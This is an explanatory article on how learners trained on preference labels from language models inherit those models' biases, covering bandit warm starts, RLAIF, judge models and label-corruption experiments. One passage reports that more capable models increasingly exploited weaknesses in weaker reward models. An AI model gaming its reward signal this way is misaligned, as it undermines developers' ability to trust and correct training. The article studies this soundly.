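# Inherited bias in learners trained on preference labels from a language model

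## What does it mean for a learner to inherit a language model's bias?

Many learning systems depend on knowing which of two things people prefer, such as which of two fundraising emails a donor would rather answer or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Asking people takes time and money, so developers often ask a large language model instead and train the system on its answers. The language model is called the *surrogate*, the system trained on its choices is the *downstream learner*, and the people whose preferences the learner should reflect are the *target population*. If the surrogate's preferences differ from the target population's in a consistent direction, the learner tends to start out with the same difference, which is called *inherited bias*.

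In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) trained a recommender before it had any users. Its task was to predict, from a person's background, which of two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that person would be more likely to accept. They made up 10,000 people with ages, incomes, religions and political views, had a language model play each of them and choose between vaccines, and trained the recommender on those choices. They then ran it on the real answers of 1,970 survey participants, updating it as the answers came in. It made fewer early mistakes than a recommender without this initial training. But everything it had learned before the first real answer, including any rule about how older people weigh side effects, came from the language model, so if the model was wrong about older people, the recommender started out wrong about them too.

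Alamdari and colleagues expected some mismatch, but they argue that simulated preferences only have to work better than the alternative, a recommender that starts by guessing. The models they used (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small) are now several generations old, but the argument doesn't depend on those particular models.

### Preference labels and the scores behind them

The recommender learned, in rehearsal and afterwards, from *preference labels*, which record that one of two options was preferred to the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. Labels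 like this are popular because they take little work to supply. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that picking a good answer out of several takes far less work than writing one.

A label shows which option won and leaves out by how much. To recover the strength of a preference, statisticians use the *Bradley–Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a hidden score s and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

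P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, a lead of two points gives it 88%, and no finite lead makes the result certain. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every option changes nothing, and we can infer only relative scores from the labels.

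Giving each option its own score doesn't work when the options are new every time, as a chatbot's answers are, so the score has to be a function of the option's features. In the simplest version, each feature has a weight, the score is the weighted sum, and fitting the weights is logistic regression on the feature differences between the two options. A *reward model* is a scoring function of this kind for the outputs of a language model. Developers usually make one by taking an existing language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then use these numbers to train another model.

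### A bandit and a language model

The vaccine recommender is a *contextual bandit*, a system that reads each arriving person's features, picks an option, and gets feedback only on that option. It has to split its choices between options that look best so far and options on which it has too little data. *Regret* is the total reward that the best available option would have earned for each person, minus the total that the bandit's picks earned. If the best email draws a donation from 6 donors in 100 and the bandit keeps sending one that draws 5, its regret after 1,000 donors is 10 donations.

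With a *cold start*, meaning no preference data, a bandit's first picks are close to random, so the first people it serves get worse picks. A *warm start* begins from parameters already fitted to earlier or synthetic data. The older method used detailed records of how past users behaved in similar campaigns. Simulated choices replace those records, which are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems.

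The human answers in the vaccine experiment came from a *conjoint survey*, in which people choose between options whose attributes the researchers vary at random. Each participant saw five pairs of vaccines, and each vaccine was described by eight attributes, including its efficacy, how long protection lasted and the possible side effects. There were 576 possible descriptions. Because random variation keeps the attributes uncorrelated, researchers can estimate from the choices how much weight people put on each one separately. They can then show the same pairs to a language model and compare its weights with people's.

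Chatbots and other language models also learn from surrogates. *AI feedback* means preference labels from one language model that developers use to train another. The surrogate compares pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model to its picks (or use its verdicts directly), and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This setup is mathematically close to the bandit. Liu and colleagues note that many methods treat the prompt as the context, the response as the option, and the reward model's score as the reward.

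Once the vaccine bandit is in use, every real choice updates its parameters, but a language model may be trained on few human labels after its round of AI feedback, so it has less data to correct any errors it learned from the surrogate.

### From Constitutional AI to the judges of 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made AI feedback well known with Constitutional AI, a method it published in 2022. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, and developers train it on the rewrites. Then the model produces pairs of answers, an AI evaluator picks the better one in each pair, and developers use those picks to train a reward model or the model itself. In 2023, researchers at Google compared the general recipe, RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), with training on human labels. Liu and colleagues report that AI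 feedback could match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. The models in those comparisons are long out of date, but the cost argument has become stronger as AI evaluators have improved.

By 2026, published training recipes commonly used a language model to judge answers, at least for tasks where no program can check the result. The judge is usually a *generative reward model*, which writes out its reasoning about an answer before scoring it. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. NVIDIA built its judge for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from a version of the Ultra model itself. In October, for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a new version of the judge compared every answer with one from Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) is a Qwen model from Alibaba,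 trained further for the role, so one company's product can inherit biases from another company's model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further by dropping the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model under training grades answers against written rubrics, with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The surrogate and the downstream learner are then the same network. This makes training efficient, but if the model has the same mistaken preference when writing and when grading, little besides the rubrics and those few annotations can correct it.

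Anthropic is less specific about how it trains its models. It was still using Constitutional AI in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) described Claude criticising and revising its own responses instead of relying solely on human feedback. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document has "a crucial role" in training. In its October summaries of the Claude 5.5 models, Anthropic (2026) says that post-training (the stage after a model has learned from raw text) aims at the constitution's values, and it lists synthetic data from other models among the training data. Synthetic data includes more than preference labels, so this is weaker evidence than the NVIDIA and DeepSeek reports.

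People are still involved in the process. NVIDIA added newly collected preference data for Nemotron 3.5, and *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, uses answers by human experts as anchors for style. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, still call human feedback the dominant approach to alignment. The line between human and model feedback is also blurry, because many of the judge models have had some training on human choices. They are still surrogates, because their verdicts are the ones used during the training run, and human judgment enters only through what the judge learned earlier.

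### Systematic differences, random errors and blind spots

Some developers of these methods name the risk themselves. The ethics statement of *MatrixReward* (2026), which proposes a way to turn language-model judgements into rewards, warns that models trained this way "may inherit the judges' systematic biases". The important word is "systematic". Liu and colleagues put the general problem in terms of two probabilities: AI feedback replaces the chance that a human would choose A over B with the chance that an AI would. One can then ask how the two probabilities come apart. A surrogate's score for option y, shown to person x or in answer to prompt x, divides into three parts:

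surrogate score(x, y) = human score(x, y) + b(x, y) + e

Here b is the *systematic term*, which is the same whenever the surrogate is given the same kind of person and the same kind of option. The last part, e, is *random error*, which averages to zero and does not depend on the person or the option. A *random label error* is a wrong label that is equally likely for every kind of person and option.

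A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose donors rate a personal email half a point above a formal one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 62% of them choose the personal email. If the surrogate has no leaning but reverses one label in five at random, the personal email still wins 57% of the time. A learner trained on these labels underestimates the preference but gets its direction right. Now suppose the surrogate makes no random errors but has a one-point leaning towards formal prose. The personal email is then half a point behind and wins only 38% of comparisons. The learner sends the formal email, and further labels from the same surrogate only make the estimate of 38% more precise.

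Because the labels depend only on score differences, b distorts them only when it differs between the options being compared. A surrogate that rates every email two points too high produces the same labels as it would without the inflation. One that adds the two points only to long emails can change which email it prefers. If it does so only when the donor is a man, the errors are confined to the labels for men. The bias to look for in a surrogate is therefore one that favours one option over another, whether for everyone or only for some people.

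A leaning adds weight to something that people care about less, or not at all. The opposite error is a *blind spot*, a feature or group that matters to human choices and that the surrogate ignores or misjudges. If people value each extra year of a vaccine's protection at 0.8 points and the surrogate ignores duration, then b contains −0.8 points for every year. This cancels the human weight exactly, so the surrogate's labels contain no sign that duration matters to people. A blind spot can also affect a particular group of people. The systematic term may be close to zero for most of the population but strongly favour some options over others for people over seventy. The surrogate then agrees with human choices in nearly all cases but is a poor guide to what older people want.

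Reinforcement learning makes systematic error matter more. The optimisation favours whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores go to answers that the reward model overrates, so the language model does not simply absorb the reward model's average error. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that as NVIDIA's models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or weaker than the model being trained. Judges that reason before scoring helped but still failed in a substantial number of cases, so NVIDIA built a larger judge of this kind and trained it on more data.

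All of this takes the human score as the standard, so it matters whose score is used. Human labels contain errors and prejudices of their own. People also disagree, but the simple Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone who supplies labels shares one set of scores. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, among other things, and warn that ignoring this variation can leave a model out of line with its target population. PRISM was created partly to study such disagreement. It covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries and records their backgrounds, so that the differences between them can be used as information.

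Measuring a surrogate's bias requires first choosing whose preferences the human score represents. It could represent the average of a population, the preference of one subgroup, or the taste of a single person, and a surrogate may match one of these well and another badly. In the vaccine experiment, the human score comes from 1,970 people surveyed before COVID-19 vaccines were widely available, so agreement with it is evidence about people like them at that time. The same caution applies to human labels added to correct the bias, because annotators who differ from the target population can be further from its preferences than the surrogate was.

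## How is a bandit pre-trained on simulated preferences, and what does it gain?

Alamdari and colleagues tested their method, Contextual Bandits with LLM Initialization (CBLI), on the vaccine recommender and on fundraising emails. Only the vaccine test used real human preferences, so the two results are evidence for quite different things. The team presented CBLI in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and other researchers have since extended it and used it as a baseline.

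### From made-up people to preference labels

CBLI begins with a list of traits that users might have, such as age, occupation and past donations. For each synthetic user, a program draws a combination of traits at random and writes it out as a short description. The traits, represented as a list of numbers, are the bandit's context. CBLI then prompts the surrogate with the description and two options, instructing it to pretend to be this person and pick the option the person would choose.

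Alamdari and colleagues also tried asking the language model to score each option separately from 0 to 100. The four kinds of email in their test got almost the same average score across all the synthetic donors. Pairwise comparisons separated them much better, so CBLI uses those. Clear differences are easier for a bandit to learn, but no human donor had judged the emails, so the differences could have come from the language model's own biases.

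The experimenters show the surrogate each pair in both orders, because language models often favour an option for its position. Suppose a surrogate picks whichever email comes first ten percentage points more often than it should. Each email gains ten points in one order and loses ten in the other, so the bias cancels out. Swapping the order doesn't remove a bias towards formal prose, which favours the formal email in both orders.

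When there are a few options, the surrogate compares every pair several times, and a program counts how often each option wins. The rescaled count becomes that option's reward for that synthetic user. When there are hundreds of options, as with the vaccines, CBLI draws pairs at random and stores each result.

An appendix to the paper shows why win counts can stand in for rewards. Suppose a donor would respond to email i with probability pᵢ, and the surrogate's choices work as if it drew one yes-or-no response to each email. If only one email gets a yes, that email wins. If the two responses match, a coin flip decides. Email i then beats email j with probability

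pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) + ½[pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)] = ½(pᵢ − pⱼ + 1)

Adding this up over all K emails gives

expected wins of i = (K/2)pᵢ + C

where C is the same for every email. A higher response rate always means more expected wins, so ranking the emails by wins also ranks them by response rate.

The counts are a poor guide to the size of the rewards. C depends on all the response rates together, so you can't tell from the counts whether donors answer 6% of emails or 60%. In this idealised model, the gaps between counts are proportional to the gaps between response rates, but a real language model may always pick the better email. The best of four emails then wins all six of its comparisons (three rivals in two orders), the second wins four, the third two and the last none. These gaps are the same whether the best email is slightly better than the second or ten times as good.

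Alamdari and colleagues accept the loss because finding the best option requires only the order. That holds for one person at a time, but a bandit also generalises across people. Suppose two donors in three respond slightly more often to formal emails than to personal ones (6% against 5%), and the third responds far more often to personal ones (20% against 2%). Personal emails get more responses on average, but a bandit that can't tell these donors apart would learn from the counts to send formal ones, because most donors prefer them.

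The proof also assumes that the surrogate represents the user's preferences faithfully. If it doesn't, the counts recover the surrogate's ranking just as reliably.

### What the bandit does with the labels

The bandit runs LinUCB, a standard algorithm that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested on the news stories of Yahoo's front page. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features x, which describe the person and the option together. For every available option it calculates

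score = θ̂ᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and picks the option with the highest score. The first term is the estimated reward, where θ̂ holds the current estimates of the weights. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records how much data the bandit has on each combination of features, so the bonus is large for options unlike those it has already tried and shrinks as data comes in. The number α sets the size of the bonus. LinUCB explores because a large bonus can lift an option above one with a better estimate.

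After each pick, the algorithm adds xxᵀ to A, adds x times the reward to a running total b, and recomputes the estimates as θ̂ = A⁻¹b. With a cold start, A is the identity matrix and b is zero, so every estimate is zero. CBLI first runs the same procedure on synthetic users, looking up the surrogate's reward for each pick. The surrogate can supply a reward for any option, whereas records of a past campaign would contain each person's response only to the email they received. The bandit then starts with real people using the A and b from pre-training.

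The bandit inherits the surrogate's preferences by keeping b, and a level of confidence in them by keeping A. With α = 10, the value in the paper, an option with a single feature that always equals 1 has a bonus of 10 before any data, 1 after 99 observations and 0.1 after 9,999. LinUCB treats simulated and real observations alike, so ten thousand simulated answers shrink the bonus as much as ten thousand human ones would. This avoids a lot of unnecessary exploration if the simulated answers are right, but if they are wrong, the bandit starts with wrong estimates and has little bonus left to make it try anything else.

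### Fundraising emails without donors

For the email test, GPT-4o wrote profiles of 1,000 donors, with their ages, jobs, hobbies, finances, reasons for giving and past donations. A language model then wrote each donor four emails requesting money for a humanitarian charity. One was formal, one told an emotional story, one relied on facts and statistics, and one was casual and friendly. All four were tailored to the donor, so each email to a nature lover might describe environmental projects.

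A surrogate simulated the donors by choosing between the emails, and the bandit trained on its choices. The next stage called for real donors, but Alamdari and colleagues had none, so they used GPT-4o to simulate the donors again and treated its choices as the donors' true choices. The prompt asked which message better matched the donor's interests and which would make the donor give, but the surrogate gave a single answer to both questions.

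Pre-training on labels from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or Mistral Small lowered regret over 1,000 steps by 14–17% compared with a cold start. Labels from GPT-4o lowered it by 25.75%, which is close to a ceiling because GPT-4o also graded the bandit later. Labels from the other three models gave 55–66% of that reduction.

Because GPT-4o set the standard, these figures measure how well language models agree with one another. Suppose real donors prefer the personal email but all four models favour the formal one. The bandit would learn from GPT-3.5 to send formal emails, and regret would fall because GPT-4o also favours them, even though real donors would give less. A bias in GPT-3.5 would show up as regret only if GPT-4o did not share it.

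Later research suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used some models to grade the answers of others and found that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own provider. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, where independent errors would give zero. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies, so replacing GPT-4o with a better model from another company would not fix the email experiment.

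The size of the gain is also uncertain because the cold-started bandit might have done better with a smaller α, leaving less for pre-training to improve. By Li and colleagues' formula, an α of about 2.4 is enough for the true reward to fall within the bonus of the estimate 95% of the time. With α = 10, an option in the one-feature example needs about 400 observations before its bonus falls to 0.5, which is still large for rewards between 0 and 1. The email test had only 1,000 steps for four styles, so the cold-started bandit probably spent much of the run exploring. Part of the benefit also required no simulated choices. Alamdari and colleagues pre-trained one bandit on the same made-up donors but replaced the surrogate's choices with a crude measure of how closely each email's text matched the donor's profile. That bandit's regret was 6.42% lower than the cold-started bandit's.

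### Vaccine choices by real people

The human choices in the vaccine test came from a survey reported in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020). The survey was run online on July 9, 2020, with quotas that made the sample resemble the US population. It varied seven vaccine attributes, and the bandit used all of them, although Alamdari and colleagues mention eight when describing the survey.

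The 10,000 synthetic people had the same kinds of traits as the participants, including age, income, religion, approval of Donald Trump, past flu vaccination and whether they thought vaccines were safe. After 1,000 real choices, the pre-trained bandit's regret was 19–20% lower than a cold-start bandit's, whichever model had supplied the labels.

| Source of pre-training labels | Less regret on emails (GPT-4o's choices as the standard) | Less regret on vaccines (people's choices as the standard) |
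|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.75% | 20.28% |
| Mistral Small | 16.96% | 20.39% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.70% | 19.65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.28% | 19.19% |

GPT-4o has a large lead on the emails, but Mistral Small does just as well on the vaccines. The tasks differ in other ways too, but one would expect this result if GPT-4o led on the emails mainly because it was agreeing with itself.

The percentages are reductions in mistakes, meaning picks that didn't match the participant's own answer. For example, if a cold-started bandit made 400 mistakes in 1,000 choices, a 20% reduction would leave 320. Some mistakes are unavoidable because people with the same recorded traits don't always choose alike, so pre-training removed more than 20% of the avoidable ones.

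Pre-training helped here by giving the bandit better weights, not by reducing exploration. The bandit's features are products of a person's traits and the differences between the two vaccines, such as age multiplied by the difference in efficacy. Swapping the vaccines reverses the sign of every feature, which leaves √(xᵀA⁻¹x) unchanged, so both vaccines get the same bonus and the bandit picks the one with the higher estimated reward. Because each product has its own weight, an inherited bias can be specific. For example, a mistaken belief about how older people view side effects is stored in a different weight from a belief about how they view efficacy.

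Some of what the surrogate contributed was probably common knowledge. Kreps and colleagues found that raising a vaccine's efficacy from 50% to 90% made people 16 percentage points more likely to choose it. People were 13 points less likely to choose a vaccine from China than one from the United States, and 9 points more likely to choose one endorsed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention than one endorsed by Trump. A model can guess the direction of these effects with little insight into particular people. Reducing the synthetic data from 10,000 people to 1,000 mattered less than one might expect. GPT-4o's labels still lowered regret by 17.1%, though the gain from GPT-3.5's labels fell to about 12%.

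Alamdari and colleagues also tested how much the surrogate's contribution depends on personal details. With GPT-3.5's labels and all the information available, regret was 19.2% lower than with a cold start. It was 14.8% lower when they withheld all personal and demographic information and kept only what related to COVID-19 and vaccines, and 15.3% lower with only the personal and demographic details. Either part of the information alone thus gives most of the gain, which again suggests that much of it comes from preferences most people share. The paper does not include a surrogate with no information about the person, which would have tested this directly.

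Alamdari and colleagues present the result as a privacy benefit. It also matters for bias, because a bandit that isn't given age or gender can't learn a separate rule for older people or for women. But it can still learn one for people who get flu shots, many of whom are older. Leaving out age and gender also doesn't affect a bias that the surrogate applies to everyone.

The simulated survey also lacked an option that the real one offered. Kreps and colleagues let participants refuse both vaccines, which happened in 2,071 of 9,855 choices, or 21%. The prompt for the surrogate offered only A or B, so the synthetic population contained no refusals, whatever traits it was given. A bandit trained on it can learn which vaccine a reluctant person dislikes less, but not whether that person would accept either one. Alamdari and colleagues don't explain which pick they counted as correct when a real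 participant had refused both.

### Is it enough to beat a random start?

Alamdari and colleagues knew of earlier studies in which language models' survey answers did not match the population's. They argued that the labels only have to give the bandit a better start than random choice would. A random pick between two vaccines is right half the time, so labels that are right 60% of the time still help. The vaccine result supports this argument for one survey, with total mistakes as the measure.

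The argument is strongest for the first few picks. After that, a cold-started bandit has begun to learn from people, while one with a bad warm start must overcome false information. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned labels could in theory lead to more regret than a cold start, though they saw no case of it. They cite *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), which gives an example with two options and no context. In the warm-start data, option 1 has a loss of 0.50 and option 2 has a loss of 0.55. For real users, option 1 still has a loss of 0.50, but option 2 has a loss of 0.45.

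A simpler relative of LinUCB starts from the warm-start data and picks option 1. The real feedback confirms that option 1 costs 0.50. Only the bandit's estimate for option 2 is wrong, and it gets no feedback on option 2 because it never picks it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the two options' costs differ by Δ/2, about 1/Δ³ warm-start examples are enough to stop the bandit from picking the better option for a number of rounds that grows like e^(1/Δ). In this example Δ is 0.1, so, ignoring constant factors, about a thousand examples could stop it for some 22,000 rounds. A bandit that ignored the warm-start data would find the better option far sooner. Zhang and colleagues propose using the real feedback to set how much weight the earlier data gets. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding such a safeguard to CBLI, but their experiments use the plain version.

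They also note that their measure is an average, so total regret can fall while the picks for some group get worse. They did not examine subgroups in either experiment, even though the survey recorded respondents' age, race, income and politics. They call for studies of how the effect differs between groups, and warn anyone who uses CBLI in a real system to consider the surrogate's political and other biases and its sensitivity to prompt wording.

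CBLI was an early demonstration, and later papers have reported larger gains. *LLM-PriorCB* (ICML 2026) has a language model estimate the reward of each option directly. It had lower regret than CBLI on film recommendations and on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, but its theoretical guarantee depends on how close the model's estimates are to the truth. CBLI's gain in the vaccine experiment shrank over longer runs. *Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the CBLI paper, deliberately corrupted the surrogate's labels and added surveys on immigration and travel. In some of those tests, the warm start did worse than a cold one even with uncorrupted labels.

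## Why do random mistakes fade while systematic ones persist?

A surrogate's random mistakes fall on both sides of the truth and mostly cancel out once there are enough labels, but if it makes the same mistake every time, more labels just repeat it. Bayley and colleagues worked out how both kinds of error affect a bandit with a warm start, then tested the theory on three surveys by corrupting the surrogates' labels. The theory explains a good deal, but they added only random corruption, so most of their evidence on systematic error comes from the tests in which they left the labels unchanged.

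### Two surrogates and two vaccines

Suppose people compare vaccines by efficacy and by how long protection lasts, each measured on a standard scale. They give efficacy a weight of 0.3 and duration a weight of 0.2. If one vaccine is a full unit more effective than another and otherwise the same, 80% of people choose it instead of 50%. Vaccine B is half a unit less effective than vaccine A but protects for one unit longer. Its advantage is

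0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = +0.05

so 55% of people choose B.

Now take a surrogate with the same preferences as these people, and reverse one in five of its answers at random. If people choose an option with probability y, the labels favour it with probability

0.5 + (1 − 2p)(y − 0.5)

where p is the share of reversed answers. With p = 0.2, every departure from 50% shrinks to 60% of its size. The weights become 0.18 and 0.12, and B's advantage falls to 0.03. Both weights shrink by the same factor, so the labels still rank every pair of vaccines the way people do.

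A different surrogate never slips but ignores duration. Its weights are 0.3 and 0, which puts B at −0.15, so it picks A.

More data helps only with random mistakes. Suppose the two attributes vary independently, by about one unit each, and 20% of the labels are reversed at random. With 100 labels, a learner would wrongly put A ahead of B about 30% of the time, because B's advantage of 0.03 is small compared with the noise. With 1,000 labels that happens about 4% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. If the labels come from the surrogate that ignores duration, the learner gets the comparison wrong more than 99% of the time with only 100 labels, and a larger sample removes the small chance of getting it right by luck.

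*Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a study of data annotation by language models, gives the exact condition for unbiased weights in ordinary regression, which is that the labelling error averages zero for every combination of features. The surrogate that ignores duration violates this condition because its error depends on duration. Random reversals violate it too, because they move a strong preference further towards 50% than a weak one, which shrinks the weights. But a bandit can still choose well with shrunken weights as long as the ranking is right.

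### How the surrogate's error enters the bandit

Call the true human weights θ* and the weights from pre-training θ₀. In the version of the method that Bayley and colleagues analyse, the bandit starts with

A₀ = XᵀX + τI and θ₀ = A₀⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X has one row of features for each synthetic choice, y holds the surrogate's labels, and τ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable where data are scarce. The *prior error* is the distance between the two sets of weights, measured with A₀:

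B₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀA₀(θ₀ − θ*)]

If there is only one feature and it varies by about one unit, A₀ is roughly the number of synthetic labels, N, and B₀ is √N times the error in the weight. The same error therefore gives a larger B₀ when there are more synthetic labels. This makes sense because a bandit that treats simulated choices as real takes longer to correct an error that more of them support.

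After t real choices, the bandit's weights are θ̂ₜ and its data matrix is Vₜ, which is A₀ plus the real data. Each human response equals its expected value plus some randomness ξ. Putting this into the formula for θ̂ₜ and subtracting θ* gives

θ̂ₜ − θ* = Vₜ⁻¹[A₀(θ₀ − θ*) + Σ ξₛxₛ]

The first term in the brackets is the error that the bandit brought with it from pre-training, and the second is the noise in the human responses. Because Vₜ contains everything in A₀ and more, the first term can never contribute more than B₀. A standard result limits the second to a quantity βₜ that grows very slowly. For any option with features x, the error in the estimated reward is then, with high probability,

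|xᵀ(θ̂ₜ − θ*)| ≤ (βₜ + B₀)√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x)

LinUCB's exploration bonus is α times the same square root. The bonus is guaranteed to cover the error only if α is at least βₜ + B₀, so a bandit with a bad prior needs to explore more. Bayley and colleagues kept α at 10 in all their experiments, although they estimated B₀ at 26.9 to 62.3. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the bandits they ran and doesn't predict their results, though it helps to explain them.

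### What happens to B₀ as the synthetic data grows

Two things can separate θ₀ from θ* apart from ordinary sampling noise. Reversing a share p of the labels multiplies the weights by 1 − 2p, which creates an error of −2pθ*. A systematic difference between the surrogate's preferences and people's creates an error Δ, defined as the weights that fit the synthetic labels minus the weights that fit the human ones. When there is plenty of synthetic data, the expected squared prior error is at most about

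4p² θ*ᵀXᵀXθ* + σ²d for reversed labels

ΔᵀXᵀXΔ + σ²d for a systematic difference

where d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of the noise in a label.

XᵀX grows in proportion to the number of labels, but σ²d does not grow. As labels accumulate, the error that sampling noise causes in each weight shrinks, which exactly offsets the bandit's greater confidence in that weight. Δ does not shrink, so its contribution to B₀ grows with the number of labels. In the vaccine example with σ = 0.5, noise contributes about 0.7 to B₀ whether there are 10,000 labels or 40,000. Ignoring duration is an error of 0.2 in one weight, so it contributes 20 with 10,000 labels and 40 with 40,000. The bandit's weight on duration is equally wrong in both cases, but correcting it takes four times as many human choices with 40,000 labels.

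The formula for reversed labels also contains XᵀX, so random reversals do lasting damage to the size of the weights. B₀ measures how far the weights are from the truth, regardless of whether the error changes any decision. In the vaccine example, reversing 30% of the labels gives weights of 0.12 and 0.08 and, with 10,000 labels, a B₀ of about 21.6, which is worse than the 20 for the surrogate that ignores duration. Yet the weights learned from the randomly reversed labels rank every pair of vaccines correctly, while the weights learned from that surrogate's labels do not.

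### Three surveys and four surrogates

In tests published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Bayley and colleagues reused the COVID-19 vaccine survey and added two more. In a survey by Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins, Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit. In one by David Miller and Serena Smith, they chose between US holiday destinations, some of them in states that had weakened their democratic institutions. The surrogates were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, all weak by the standards of late 2026. Each supplied 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 labels, and the results are averages over ten runs.

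With GPT-4o's labels on the vaccine survey, the warm start still helped despite a surprising amount of corruption. The table shows the reduction in regret compared with a cold start, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the warm start did worse.

| Share of labels reversed | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.81 ± 1.31% | 11.52 ± 0.75% |
| 30% | 4.19 ± 1.71% | 7.49 ± 0.93% |
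| 40% | 2.18 ± 1.75% | 2.98 ± 1.62% |
| 50% | −3.85 ± 2.02% | −7.78 ± 4.04% |
| 70% | −7.94 ± 3.55% | −32.37 ± 2.30% |

The factor 1 − 2p explains most of this pattern. It is positive when fewer than 50% of the labels are reversed, so the labels still rank the vaccines correctly on average and the warm start helps. Reversals multiply the preference signal by 1 − 2p but leave the noise about the same, so N labels carry roughly as much information as (1 − 2p)²N clean ones. With 30% reversed, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,600 clean labels. They lowered regret by 7.5%, compared with 7.8% for 1,000 clean labels and 10.9% for 3,000. With 40% reversed, they are equivalent to only about 400, but the bandit still gives them the weight of 10,000 clean labels.

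When more than 50% of labels are reversed, the factor is negative and most labels name the option that the surrogate ranked lower. This error is systematic because every preference points the wrong way, so more labels make the result worse. With 70% reversed, going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 increased the loss from 8% to 32%.

When exactly half the labels were reversed at random, regret was 7.8% higher than with a cold start. This result is more puzzling, because each label is then a coin toss with no information about anybody's preferences. The likely reason is that coin tosses don't add up to exactly zero, and random mistakes fade only relative to a signal that grows faster than they do, which these labels lack. In the running total from which LinUCB computes its weights, 10,000 coin tosses leave a random residue of around 50 for each feature that varies by one unit. A real choice adds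 only about 0.3 for a feature with a weight of 0.3, so it takes some 170 real choices to match the residue. After 1,000 coin tosses it takes only about 50, which fits the smaller loss of 3.9% for the smaller sample.

The other surveys show much smaller effects. With 10,000 labels and no corruption, the reductions in regret were:

| Surrogate | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.52 ± 0.75% | 0.45 ± 1.58% | 3.78 ± 0.91% |
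| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.45 ± 1.17% | 0.04 ± 2.22% | 2.63 ± 0.76% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.57 ± 0.96% | −1.40 ± 2.86% | 0.80 ± 0.89% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.08 ± 1.15% | 0.18 ± 2.13% | −2.52 ± 2.56% |

Six of the twelve intervals, including all four for immigration, contain zero. Llama's 1.4% loss on immigration has an interval of nearly 3 points either way and could easily reflect no effect, though Bayley and colleagues describe it as harm from the warm start.

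The evidence of harm is stronger for Qwen on travel. The intervals for 1,000 labels (−1.44 ± 0.96%) and 3,000 labels (−2.36 ± 1.87%) exclude zero, though the interval for 10,000 labels just includes it. Nobody had tampered with these labels, so the gap between simulated and human preferences was apparently wide enough to make the bandit worse than one that started with nothing, though only by two or three per cent.

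The study doesn't identify which preferences Qwen got wrong. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it opened with the statement that "some states have recently passed policies that weaken democratic principles". With that statement before every choice, the model could easily give more weight to politics than a person planning a holiday would. Bayley and colleagues used one fixed prompt per survey and acknowledge that small changes in wording can shift the labels.

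A surrogate can be systematically wrong and still be worth using. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) found substantial misalignment between several language models and people in conjoint surveys, including one on vaccines. Those models are old now, but the finding fits the later bandit results, in which all four surrogates lowered regret on vaccines even though Δ was clearly not zero for any of them. The surrogates got enough right, perhaps mostly common knowledge such as the appeal of high efficacy, to outweigh their errors.

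### Random answers are a weaker dose of flipping

Bayley and colleagues also replaced some of the labels with random answers instead of reversing them. This never made the vaccine bandit consistently worse than a cold start, even when they replaced 70% of the labels. They conclude that random noise is mild, whereas reversed labels introduce "directional" distortions that can cancel the benefit of a warm start.

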